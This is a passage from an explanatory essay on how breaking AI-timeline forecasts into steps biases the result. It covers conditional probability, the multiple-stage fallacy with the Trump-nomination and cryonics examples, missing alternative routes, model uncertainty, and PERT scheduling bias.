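# Biases in forecasting AI milestones by multiplying prerequisite steps

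## How forecasters build an AI date out of steps

A forecast of advanced AI is usually a date, or a probability that some event happens by a date. Forecasters can make a direct estimate for the event as a whole. They can also use decomposition, which means listing the things that have to happen first, estimating each one separately, and combining the estimates by arithmetic.

Breaking AI progress into steps has produced very different forecasts. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied ten probabilities together and got 0.4%. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose model also breaks progress into stages. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they expect AI that can replace all of a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows progress by much. The results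 differ partly because the two groups were forecasting different events.

### The milestone and its steps

A milestone is the event whose date or probability forecasters are estimating. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, ask that it be specific enough for people to agree later on whether it happened. Defining an AI milestone that specifically is harder than it sounds.

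Transformative AI here means AI able to do nearly all economically valuable work at about human cost or less. The definition follows *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023), which also includes strategically valuable tasks. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, uses the term for any AI powerful enough to bring about a "new, qualitatively different future". Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, count AI that replaces humans in half or more of economically useful work. Their survey of people at three AI conferences in 2018 shows that the choice of threshold alone can move a date by 40 years. The median respondent put even odds on AI systems being able to do half of the tasks that humans are paid for within 10 years, 90% within 25 years, and 99% within 50.

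A step is an event that the forecaster believes must happen before the milestone can. One hypothetical milestone is that, by the end of 2032, some company sells an AI architect, a system that takes a building from the client's brief to finished drawings for no more than a human practice would charge. Suppose this requires three steps: someone finds a suitable algorithm (A), someone builds enough computing power to train it (B), and the cost of running the trained system falls below an architect's fee (C).

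### Conditional probability and the chain rule

Say the forecaster gives the algorithm a 60% chance of turning up by the end of 2032. Without assuming anything about the algorithm, the chance of having enough computing power might be 50%, which is the unconditional probability. But if the algorithm works, investors have a reason to pay for the data centres, so the chance might be 70%. This is the conditional probability, written P(B given A). The forecaster needs this number to multiply the steps, but it is easy to use the unconditional one by mistake.

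The chain rule of probability calls for the conditional number at every step after the first:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Out of 100 imagined futures, 60 contain the algorithm. Of those 60, 70% also contain the computing power, which leaves 42. If running costs fall far enough in half of those, 21 futures contain all three steps, so the probability of the milestone is 21%. A milestone probability obtained by multiplying the probabilities of its steps in this way is called a product forecast.

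Now suppose the same forecaster, with the same beliefs, mistakenly multiplies unconditional probabilities. Computing power is present in 50 of the 100 futures (the 42 above, plus 8 of the 40 in which nobody finds the algorithm), and low running costs are present in, say, 30. The product is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 9%. This is less than half the probability that those beliefs imply, so the AI architect looks too far off.

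Multiplying unconditional probabilities makes a milestone look further away when success at one step makes the next more likely, but the error can also go the other way. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that a world on course for transformative AI would build chip factories much faster than today's world, which raises one of their factors. They also assume that such a world would face more regulation and a higher risk of war, which lowers others. Unconditional probabilities for regulation and war would have made their milestone look nearer than they believed it to be.

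The chain rule is a theorem, but people can dispute whether the list of steps fits the milestone. The 21% is the probability that all three steps happen. It equals the probability of an AI architect only if the milestone requires every step and is certain to happen once all three are in place. The figure is too high if the list omits a fourth requirement, perhaps a change in building regulations, and too low if some company could reach the milestone without one of the three steps.

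### Multiplying, adding and taking the latest

Forecasters multiply the probabilities of steps to estimate how likely an outcome is by a given date. Karnofsky, for example, put about a two in three chance on transformative AI arriving this century. Given that, he put at least a one in two chance on a world soon afterwards in which humans are no longer the main force in events. Given both, he put at least a one in two chance on whatever is then in charge being able to create a stable civilization across the galaxy. Multiplying these gives at least one in six. One might have guessed a number like that without multiplying, but the product shrinks quickly as steps are added, and even ten steps at 90% each come to 35%. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls making an event look improbable in this way the multiple-stage fallacy.

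Other forecasters want a date, so they estimate how long each step takes. If the steps must happen one after another, they add the durations. Suppose the algorithm takes three years from the end of 2026, the computing power another two, and the fall in running costs one more. The total is six years, which puts the AI architect at the end of 2032. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used this method in *Timelines Forecast* for part of the AI 2027 scenario. They listed the gaps between AI that does well on a test of research engineering and AI that outperforms a company's best programmers, defined the gaps so that they "must be crossed sequentially", and added up the months needed to cross them.

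Adding up the best guess for each stage can make AI look too near. Suppose each of the three stages of the AI architect has a 70% chance of taking the time stated and a 30% chance of taking twice as long, and that delays are independent. The stated time is then the most likely one for each stage, but the chance that all three run to time is only 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. The probability of having the AI architect does not pass one half until the end of 2034, two years later than the sum of the best guesses. *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) reports a similar pattern among users of The Uncertain Future, an early web tool that asked for a probability distribution on each component of an AI forecast. For many users, the storyline they regarded as the main one held only a minority of their own total probability.

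A sum also leaves out any stage the forecaster hasn't thought of, which again makes AI look too near. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project allowed for this in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group's model sometimes moves very quickly from automated coding to AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To cover "unknown serial bottlenecks", Halstead gave each simulated run a 25% chance of taking at least six months to make that transition.

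If the steps can run at the same time, the milestone has to wait only for the slowest. If three separate groups start on the algorithm, the computing power and the running costs at the end of 2026, and need three years, two years and one year as before, the AI architect arrives at the end of 2029. The same estimates gave 2032 when the steps were done one after another. In practice, the work usually overlaps in part. For example, a company can build data centres while its researchers are still looking for the algorithm. A forecaster who treats overlapping steps as sequential gets a date that is too late, while assuming overlap where there is none gives a date that is too early. Engineers planning large projects have dealt with both arrangements since the 1950s, using a method called PERT (Program Evaluation and Review Technique).

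Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) forecasts when whole brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain in software, will arrive. The model treats computing hardware, brain scanning and neuroscience as prerequisites. Sandberg simulated 100,000 random scenarios, each with a date for each of the three technologies, and used the latest date as the arrival date for emulation. In half of the scenarios where emulation arrived, it did so before 2064. Hardware came last in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

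Sandberg repeated the exercise with a different historical series on the price of computing. The median moved only from 2064 to 2059, but neuroscience was now the last to arrive in 51% of scenarios, and the share in which hardware never became good enough rose from 20% to 51%. The median can stay fairly stable even when the parts change a lot. Sandberg acknowledged that the inputs were largely his own guesses. The choice of parts is also a judgement. A later memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, divides the same milestone into two technical challenges instead of three.

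Taking the latest finish date and multiplying probabilities are closely related methods, because the last step finishes by 2032 if and only if every step has finished by 2032. A product forecast therefore estimates the probability that all steps are finished by one chosen year, and Sandberg's simulation gives that probability for every year at once.

### Why split the question at all

Many forecasters have estimated the date of AI directly, which is much less work than breaking the problem into steps. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for AI with human-level abilities. They compared the task of dating AI with a list, drawn from research on expert judgement, of the conditions under which experts do well or badly. The task looked nearly hopeless, mainly because forecasters get almost no feedback on whether they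 were right. But the list also said that experts do better when a problem can be broken into parts, which forecasters can do themselves. Armstrong and Sotala recommended "decomposing the problem as far as it will go", and remarked that surprisingly many forecasters did not do this.

The recommendation is sensible, but the evidence for it was thin. Experts may do well in fields whose problems are easy to break into parts, but it doesn't follow that forcing any problem into parts will help. The collection of predictions did not settle the matter either. Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts' dates looked just like those of non-experts, but AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that this finding came from a misread spreadsheet column, and both of them agree. The column recorded how each forecaster had made a prediction, so they had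 actually compared, very roughly, dates based on bare expert opinion with dates based on something else, such as a model. The two sets looked alike, which is mildly discouraging for anyone who builds models, but the categories were too muddled to support much of a conclusion.

The stronger reasons for breaking a forecast into steps concern its reasoning more than its accuracy. A list of steps exposes hidden assumptions. Armstrong and Sotala describe a family of predictions in which AI arrives as soon as computers match some property of the brain, such as its number of operations per second. Writing out the steps of such a prediction makes it obvious that the algorithm is missing, an omission that makes AI look too near.

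The list also shows which estimates deserve the least trust. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish grind, which is progress that comes from money and hard work, from insight, which depends on an idea nobody has had yet. People are fairly good at predicting grind. Insight is harder to predict, and as an example Armstrong and Sotala ask how anyone would estimate the time to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. For the AI architect, computing power is mostly grind, but the algorithm may well require insight. If so, the 60% for the algorithm is the least reliable estimate in the chain, and readers couldn't tell that from the final 21% alone.

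Splitting the question also helps two people find out what they disagree about. Suppose a colleague gives the AI architect a 5% chance and the first forecaster gives it 21%. If they compare steps, they may find that they agree on the algorithm and the computing power, but that the colleague gives running costs a 12% chance of falling far enough and the first forecaster gives 50%. They can then look at prices. Rayhawk and colleagues designed The Uncertain Future to help users find such disagreements. They also wanted users to be able to borrow estimates, so that someone with views about AI and none about nuclear war could use the experts' figure for the risk of war and concentrate on the parts they knew. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) makes a similar argument, that a model lets forecasters weigh their considerations "transparently and explicitly" instead of in their heads.

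The *Frequently Asked Questions* for The Uncertain Future, an early forecasting tool, makes only a limited claim about accuracy, which is that two ways of reaching a number are better than one. If the figure calculated from the parts differs wildly from the forecaster's direct estimate, at least one of them is wrong. The forecaster may have reached the direct estimate by adding up the parts badly in their head, in which case the arithmetic helps. But the direct estimate may also draw on something the forecaster knows that the parts leave out, and then it is much less clear which figure to believe. FutureSearch, a company whose professional forecasters contributed to the AI 2027 work, raised the same worry in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, writing that working inside a framework "makes it hard to consider every factor".

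The makers of The Uncertain Future also admitted that their tool treated a user's uncertainties about the different parts as independent. They plainly are not, since someone who is too pessimistic about one technology is probably too pessimistic about the others. The makers concluded that the tool gave too little probability to both very early dates and very long stagnation. Because the same simplification can mislead in either direction, it is hard to correct a decomposed forecast with a general rule, such as always shading it earlier. Forecasters have to work out which direction each way of combining steps errs in, and when its result is still better than a direct estimate.

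## What goes wrong when step probabilities are multiplied

In an August 2015 article titled "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", Nate Silver, the statistician who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for US president. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, lists the stages: a free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame at the party convention. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of surviving each stage, and multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%, or roughly 2%.

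By March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver had given him a 50% chance at each of the remaining two, which implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination. Prediction markets, where people bet on events and prices serve as probabilities, put his chance at 74%. Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and errors of reasoning, used the gap between these estimates as his main example of the multiple-stage fallacy. Trump later won the nomination.

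The win alone does not show that 2% was wrong, since events with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty. The gap in March is better evidence, because it concerns the chance of passing the last two stages after passing the first four. But the comparison is a little unfair to Silver, because the traders knew how Trump had passed those four stages, including the margins and the state of the opposition, while a forecaster in August could only suppose that he would pass them somehow. Yudkowsky also chose the example after the forecast had started to go wrong, and admitted that it was too late to register a disagreement in advance.

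In his own account of the error, published in May 2016, Silver put most of the blame elsewhere. Morris (2016), in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*, reports that FiveThirtyEight had no statistical model for its early forecasts and had turned "subjective odds" into percentages, which made them look more precise than they were. Silver thought there was too little history to build a model on, since the present nomination process dates only from 1972. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes him as writing "We didn't just get unlucky" and calling the early forecasts overconfident. He also warned against overcorrecting after one surprise.

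The two explanations are compatible. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, discusses a suggestion in Silver's account that the starting probability should have been 10–12%. The probabilities of the six stages would have to average about 70% to produce that result. An estimate of 70% would hardly have stood out at any single stage, but raising all six from 50% to 70% makes the final probability more than seven times larger.

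By winter, Silver had also stopped following the original chain. In early January, before Iowa and New Hampshire voted, Trump had passed at most two stages, so multiplying the 50% chances for the remaining stages gave no more than about 6%. According to Morris, Silver was giving Trump a 12 or 13% chance, so Trump's survival had raised Silver's estimate by more than the August numbers implied.

### Steps that share a cause

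Yudkowsky's first objection is that people multiply unconditional probabilities where the chain rule requires conditional ones. He suspected that Silver had pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates in the spring. A Trump who reached that stage would already have won several states, making him a stronger candidate than he was in August.

The size of the error depends on how strongly shared conditions affect the steps. Suppose an AI milestone requires six steps, and the forecaster thinks a fast world and a slow world are equally likely. In the fast world, perhaps one where investors keep funding research, each step has a 90% chance of happening in time, compared with 10% in the slow world. Within either world, the steps are independent.

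Judged from today, every step has a 50% chance, which is the average of 90% and 10%. Multiplying six of these gives 1.6%, the same as Silver's product. But the true probability that all six steps happen is

0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ = 26.6%

This is 17 times higher. Nearly all of the probability comes from the fast world, where six successes in a row are slightly more likely than not.

The chain rule gives the same 26.6% if the forecaster uses the right conditional probabilities. Out of 100 imagined futures, 50 are fast and 50 are slow. The first step succeeds in 45 of the fast ones and 5 of the slow ones, so after one success the chance that the future is fast is 90%. The probability of the second step is therefore 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10%, or 82%. After two successes the future is almost certainly fast, and each later step has a probability close to 90%.

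| Step | Correct probability given the earlier steps | True chance of getting this far | Chance if every step counts as 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 82% | 41% | 25% |
| 3 | 89% | 36.5% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 89.9% | 32.8% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 90.0% | 29.5% | 3.1% |
| 6 | 90.0% | 26.6% | 1.6% |

After four steps have succeeded, the remaining two should be given an 81% chance of both happening, but multiplying their original 50% probabilities gives 25%. These figures are close to those in the Trump case, where the market probability was 74% and the chained estimate was 25%. Readers shouldn't put much weight on the similarity, because the invented example uses extreme step probabilities of 90% and 10%. With 70% in a fast world and 30% in a slow one, the true probability of all six steps falls to 5.9%. The product is still 1.6%, so multiplying makes the milestone look almost four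 times less likely than it is.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, traders made this mistake by treating mortgage defaults as roughly independent. A University of Surrey blog post (2011) illustrates the effect of correlation with ice cream. If each customer's choice tends to match the previous one's, the chance of ten customers in a row all choosing chocolate rises to 13%. Traders pooled large numbers of risky mortgages because they thought the borrowers were unlikely to default together. Pooling does reduce risk, but they hugely underestimated the chance of many defaults at once.

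Knowing about conditional probabilities doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Yudkowsky also argues that people update too little on success they have only imagined. Someone who sees Trump win four contests revises their whole picture of the election, but someone asked in August to suppose that he has won them tends to keep most of the old picture and raise their estimate slightly. Later experiments bear on how general this is. Suppose the forecaster in the six-step example conditions each estimate on the earlier steps but moves only halfway from 50% to the correct probability. The steps after the first then come out between 66% and 70%, and the product is 7.9%, less than a third of the right answer.

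Ignoring shared causes makes an AI milestone look too far off, but the milestone looks too near if the forecaster ignores that success at one step makes another less likely. Suppose two steps each have a 50% chance but need the same scarce electricity, so success at one cuts the chance of the other to 30%. The probability of both is then 15%, but multiplying 50% by 50% gives 25%. Both biases come from overlooking how the steps are related in the world. Correlated errors are a separate problem, in which the forecaster's own mistakes push several estimates in the same direction.

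### Routes missing from the list

Yudkowsky also charges that people overlook alternative routes, which reach the milestone without one of the listed steps. To correct for this, forecasters add the futures in which such a route succeeds. In the AI architect example, all three steps happened in 21 futures out of 100. Suppose that in 8 of the other 79 some company reaches the milestone anyway, perhaps by finding an algorithm that needs no new data centres. The probability is then 29%. The size of the correction depends on how likely the alternative routes are to work, and forecasters can't judge that until someone names the routes.

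Philosophers of religion debated a version of this argument years before the Trump forecast. Alvin Plantinga argued that any historical case for Christian doctrine depends on a series of claims, each only probable given the ones before it. He assigned them probabilities of around 0.8 and 0.9, which he considered generous, and the product was 0.35. Swinburne (2004), in *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"*, replied that the conclusion could be true even if some of the intermediate claims were false, so the product is only a lower bound. Plantinga himself had written that the probability was "equal to or greater than" the product, but Swinburne thought readers could easily miss how much this concession might matter.

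A long list gives more opportunities for a bypass. Ten steps with a 60% chance each have a combined probability of 0.6%. If there is a 10% chance of getting around any step that fails, each factor rises only from 60% to 64%, but the product nearly doubles, to 1.2%. A forecaster could reasonably dismiss the bypass at any one step as too unlikely to matter, but ignoring all ten roughly halves the estimate.

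It isn't always clear whether a mistake counts as overlooking an alternative route. Yudkowsky thought that alternative routes had played no critical part in Silver's error. Arbital counts one, because Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a convention fight and so never had to survive the sixth. One could equally say that the sixth stage needed a conditional probability close to 100%, because a candidate who arrives with a majority of delegates is unlikely to lose the nomination. The correction to the product is about the same either way.

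### Numbers pulled towards the middle

Yudkowsky also argues that people tend to assign moderate probabilities no matter what they are asked. If so, anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages, even when readers choose the probabilities themselves.

If a milestone requires ten steps, each with a true conditional probability of 95%, the chance of all ten happening is 60%. A forecaster who shades every estimate one fifth of the way towards 50% would put each step at 86%. No single estimate looks badly wrong, but multiplying all ten gives the milestone only a 22% chance.

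People who have read about overconfidence may be especially prone to this. Yudkowsky pointed out that for the market's 74% to make sense, the last two stages must have had probabilities of something like 90% and 80%. In ordinary conversation those estimates would have sounded reckless, and someone would have objected that events people call 90% likely happen less often than that. That objection is often justified for a single estimate, but a forecaster who applies it at every stage of a long chain ends up very confident that the milestone won't happen.

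In some chains, the step probabilities really are close to 100%. Swinburne gives the example of a box of 100 widgets, from which someone draws 90 at random and finds that all are red. Swinburne considers 0.9 a reasonable probability that all 100 are red. This equals the probability that the 91st is red, times the probability that the 92nd is red given that the 91st was, and so on up to the 100th. These ten factors must average about 0.99 to give 0.9. Assigning such high probabilities doesn't require overconfidence, because each factor concerns a very small additional claim that fits well with what is already known.

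When steps are less than 50% likely, the pull towards the middle raises the product instead of lowering it. Three steps with a true probability of 20% each have a 0.8% chance of all happening. If a forecaster shades each estimate one fifth of the way towards 50%, 20% becomes 26% and the product rises to 1.8%, more than twice the true probability.

When a chain mixes likely and unlikely steps, the two effects can cancel. With nine steps at 95% and one at 5%, the correct product is 3.2%. If a forecaster shades these probabilities toward 50%, to 86% and 14%, the product is 3.6%. Shading therefore makes AI look too far off mainly when the list contains many steps that are each quite likely. It may make AI look too near if the forecast depends on one scientific breakthrough that probably won't happen in time.

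The number of steps is partly up to the forecaster, and Yudkowsky adds that a "motivated skeptic" will be tempted to list more of them. Splitting a step should not change its overall probability. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a company will build enough computing power, and then splits this into finding the money and constructing the data centres, the two conditional probabilities must still multiply to 80%, as two estimates of about 89% would. If the forecaster considers each half separately and gives each 80%, the product drops to 64%, although nothing about the company has changed. Anyone can check a forecast for this error by merging two neighbouring steps, asking for a fresh estimate of the pair, and comparing it with the product of the original two estimates.

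### Doubt about the list itself

Even a careful forecaster may have the wrong list. For a very low product, this possibility can matter more than anything in the chain.

Suppose someone multiplies ten steps and gets 0.4%, the figure that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reached. They are 80% sure that the chain is right, meaning that the milestone needs every step and that the probabilities are about correct. If the chain is wrong, they would give the milestone 20%. Their overall probability should be

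0.8 × 0.4% + 0.2 × 20% = 0.32% + 4% = 4.3%

This is more than ten times the product, and over nine tenths of it comes from the possibility that the chain is wrong. The answer would have been 4.1% if the ten factors had multiplied to 0.1%, and 4.8% if they had multiplied to 1%, so most of the careful work on the factors makes little difference.

The weak point of this correction is the 20%. The forecaster estimates it directly, for the case where their best analysis has failed, so it may rest on very little evidence. If it were 2%, the overall probability would be only 0.7%. Defenders of a low product can fairly ask where the 20% came from, but they should also say what they would believe if their chain turned out to be wrong.

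The formula comes from work on catastrophic risks. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Writing X for the event and A for the soundness of the argument, they have

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

In one example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is seriously flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed. The reader should then put the risk at just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

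The chance that an argument is flawed is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also discuss a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States, which took around 30 steps to conclude that one feared disaster had a probability below two in a billion per year. If each step had one chance in ten thousand of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%, which is far larger than the calculated risk. The collider had been running for five years when other researchers found a gap in the safety argument, which they then repaired.

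These were physicists working with well-tested theories. Someone listing the prerequisites of transformative AI has much less to rely on, so 20% doubt about the list doesn't seem excessive.

Even people who understand a subject very well can make bad predictions if their model omits a mechanism. Ord and colleagues describe the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, which the designers expected to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15. The designers understood the relevant theory, but their model ignored a contribution from lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. Similarly, AI forecasters might estimate every listed step well and still be wrong because the milestone arrives by a route they left out.

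Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, a flawed argument can make the calculated probability too high as well as too low. But when that probability is already close to zero, almost any alternative is higher, so allowing for a flaw raises the estimate. For the same reason, it lowers an estimate close to 100%. Moderate forecasts barely change. Applying the same 80% and 20% to the AI architect's 21% gives 20.8%.

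The correction therefore matters most for long chains with tiny products, which make AI look too far off. It applies just as well to someone who relies on a trend line to be 99% sure that AI will arrive by a certain date. In both cases, a second forecast that does not depend on the same assumptions can reduce the doubt. Ord and colleagues give the example of a Large Hadron Collider safety report that offered three arguments against danger from black holes, each meant to hold if the earlier ones failed.

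### The case for multiplying anyway

Yudkowsky advised giving up the method. Arbital quotes him calling it "a doomed methodology", on the grounds that even Silver could not make it work. But the chain rule is a theorem, so if a product is too small, at least one factor must be too low or the milestone must be possible without one of the steps. Calling the forecast a multiple-stage fallacy doesn't show that either is true.

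The blogger Jeff Kaufman made this defence on his own behalf. In *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities*, Kaufman (2011) was deciding whether to pay about $300 a year for cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. He thought guaranteed revival would be worth about $10,000 a year to him, so he wanted at least a 1 in 33 chance of it. The guesses he had heard ranged from 1 in 2 to less than 1 in a million, with no reasons given. He therefore listed what could go wrong, such as a mistake during freezing, the collapse of society, or a future in which nobody wants to revive him, and gave each a probability.

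Yudkowsky later called this list an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that his estimates had been conditional. He had explained in a footnote to the original that each one assumed none of the earlier failures had happened. For example, his probability that the cryonics company would go out of business assumed that society had not collapsed. He had also considered what success at the earlier steps would imply. He thought it fairly unlikely that running a revived person as a computer simulation would be too expensive, because a world that had got that far would probably have cheap, powerful computers.

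Kaufman also addressed alternative routes. The obvious one was to revive the body itself instead of simulating the brain, but he gave that less than a 0.1% chance because the chemicals that protect frozen tissue are toxic. He also rejected the suggestion that he was a motivated sceptic, since he had wanted cryonics to work and had set his threshold before building the model.

Kaufman conceded that it is very hard to imagine having already seen several surprising things happen, and called this "a real downside" of the method. A reader's comment under Yudkowsky's post explains how this could affect the cryonics estimate. Kaufman's numbers implied only about a 3% chance that he would be frozen properly and stay frozen. If that did happen, there would probably be a reason, perhaps that cryonics had become large and successful. Most of the later steps would then be less likely to fail too, including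 the development of technology to read a frozen brain. Revising about 30 estimates for every possibility of this kind is a daunting job, and the commenter doubted that Kaufman had managed it.

However, a long list of steps does not lead everyone to a tiny probability. In *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, Kaufman (2012) describes explaining the conditioning to a group on a bus and taking them through 24 possible failures. Everyone settled on a number before hearing the others. The six sets of estimates, including his own, implied chances of revival from 65% down to about 1 in 1,500. An estimate of 65% requires an average success rate of about 98% across the 24 steps, so at least one person was willing to use probabilities far from 50%.

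The exercise also showed where much of the disagreement lay. Kaufman gave a 95% chance that current freezing methods fail to preserve everything necessary, while the most optimistic participant gave 0%. If Kaufman had agreed with the optimist on that one question, his overall estimate would have risen from 1 in 1,500 to about 1 in 75, still below the 1 in 33 he wanted. The exercise could not show whose estimate was better, but the two would at least know to start by asking a neuroscientist.

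Kaufman also noted that two examples are little basis for condemning a method, and he gave an example of multiplication working. Companies use conversion funnels to estimate how many people will complete a purchase or registration, multiplying the rates at which people pass each step. Kaufman said that this works much better than guessing the overall rate. The comparison only partly supports his case, because a website can count how many people reach a step and how many continue, and so measure the conditional probability directly and often. An AI forecaster has to imagine that probability for a milestone that happens only once.

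Jones (2021), in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, recounts that a NASA analysis during the Apollo programme put the chance of success below 5%. Apollo then succeeded without losing anyone in space. The estimate looks far too pessimistic, but awareness of the danger also led to an intense effort on safety, especially after the Apollo 1 disaster, and that effort may have improved the odds.

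NASA's administrator feared that such numbers would do "irreparable harm" and stopped the calculations, and the Space Shuttle's designers worked without them. Before the loss of Challenger, managers believed and testified that the probability of an accident was 1 in 100,000. A proper risk analysis afterwards found that it was about 1 in 100. Jones argues that the missing analysis contributed to several dangerous design choices, such as not giving the crew a way to escape. People with a general feeling that a project will work can overlook how many separate things have to go right. In AI forecasting, leaving out this kind of analysis makes the milestone look too near.

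### Listing routes instead of steps

Yudkowsky had objected to Kaufman's approach as early as 2012, when he called the list of failures a "bias-manipulating 'unpacking' trick" in the discussion of *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* on the forum LessWrong. He said he could make cryonics look almost certain to succeed by lumping the failures into one or two categories and dividing the routes to success more and more finely.

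The multiple-stage fallacy can also work in reverse. Someone who wants AI to look close can list many ways it might arrive, such as larger models, a better algorithm, or whole brain emulation, when the milestone needs only one of them. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion calculated what happens if people refuse to assign any probability above 99% or below 1%. A list of 100 necessary steps then limits the product to under 37%, while a list of 100 independent alternative routes gives the event a chance of more than 63%.

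Shading estimates toward the middle makes the result too high when only one of several routes has to succeed. Ten independent routes with a true chance of 5% each have a 40% chance of producing at least one success. If a forecaster shades each 5% up to 14%, as before, the figure becomes 78%. Kaufman gave a simpler example of inconsistent estimates. Someone might put the chance of war at 50%, then also give 50% for war with Russia and 50% for war with China. Unless the two wars could only happen together, the separate answers imply more than a 50% chance of war.

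Ignoring shared causes can also make a forecast too high, when any one of several events would be enough to produce the milestone. Suppose this is true of the six events in the fast and slow worlds, each of which still has a 50% chance judged from today. Treating them as independent gives a 98.4% chance that at least one happens. The correct figure is 73.4%, because in the slow world all six are likely to fail together. There may be many ways for AI to arrive, but if they all depend on continued investment, the chance that at least one succeeds is much lower than their number suggests.

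One LessWrong commenter proposed unpacking the routes to both success and failure, reasoning that this must be better than unpacking neither. Another wondered whether dividing a question so finely ruins people's ability to estimate probabilities.

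## What project scheduling shows about steps that must all finish

Engineers who plan large projects also split the work into steps, but they usually combine times instead of probabilities. Unlike AI forecasters, they normally learn within a few years whether their date was right. Their best-known method, PERT, gives dates that are too early, while the multiple-stage fallacy makes a milestone look too far off. PERT ignores the rule that the chance of several independent steps all finishing by a given date is the product of their separate chances, and careless forecasters apply that rule to steps that aren't independent.

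### How PERT works out a finishing date

The US Navy started developing PERT in January 1958 for Polaris, its programme to build submarine-launched nuclear missiles. Malcolm, Roseboom and colleagues described the method the following year in *Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation*. The programme was so large that a full plan might have needed 5,000 events, and the Navy wanted a computer to track them.

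Planners begin by listing the events that must happen before the project is complete and drawing a network that shows which ones depend on which. For each task in the network, they ask an engineer for three estimates: an optimistic time (a), the most likely time (m) and a pessimistic time (b). According to the Navy Special Projects Office's *Program Evaluation Research Task, Summary Report, Phase 1* (1958), about one similar task in a hundred might need the pessimistic time. Planners then calculate

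average time = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose a researcher thinks that finding the algorithm for the AI architect will most likely take 3 years, but could take as little as 1 or as long as 11. PERT estimates the average as (1 + 4 × 3 + 11) / 6, or 4 years. It estimates the standard deviation, which measures how far outcomes typically fall from the average, as one sixth of the range, or about 1.7 years.

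The Navy's team used each task's average time because they expected tasks to take longer than their most likely times more often than they took less. Using averages removes one of the biases that make AI look too near, which comes from adding up the most likely times. But the team had no data on how task times vary, so they chose the probability curve behind the formula by intuition.

The planner then works out when each event will happen. In one of the Navy's examples, an event can't happen until two chains of tasks are finished, which take 58 and 85 weeks on average. The planner records 85 weeks and ignores the shorter chain. Repeating this up to the final event leaves the single chain with the longest average time, which planners call the critical path. PERT's estimate for the whole project is the sum of the average times along this path.

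Another reason the team asked about small tasks was that official schedules gave dates only for large pieces of work, so an engineer estimating a small task was less likely to repeat the official deadline. Similarly, AI forecasters may know which arrival dates are popular but have no ready-made answer to repeat for a narrow technical step.

### Why the last task finishes later than expected

PERT underestimates how long a project will take when it ignores the shorter of two parallel chains of tasks. Ballesteros-Pérez (2017), in *M-PERT. A manual project duration estimation technique for teaching scheduling basics*, uses dice to explain the problem. If a task takes as many months as the number rolled on a fair die, it takes 3.5 months on average. A project that has to wait for two such tasks takes as long as the higher of two rolls, which averages about 4.5 months. With ten tasks the average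 is 5.8 months, because at least one of the dice will probably show a six.

A project can't finish until every task has finished. When task lengths are uncertain, the project's expected finish date is therefore at least as late as the expected finish date of every task. PERT reports the latest of these task dates as the date for the whole project. Möhring (2012), in *D. Ray Fulkerson and Project Scheduling*, proves that the expected finish date of a whole network is at least as late as PERT's date, and that the two are equal only if one path is certain to be the longest. The difference between them is called merge-event bias, and it makes a milestone look too near.

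For two tasks, the size of the bias is easy to derive. Suppose both task times follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with average μ and standard deviation σ. Their correlation, ρ, is 0 if the times are independent and 1 if the tasks always run early or late together. The later of two times equals their average plus half the gap between them. The average of the two is μ. The difference between them has a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − ρ)), and the average size of a normal variable centred on zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Half the gap is therefore, on average,

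½ × σ√(2(1 − ρ)) × √(2/π) = σ√((1 − ρ)/π)

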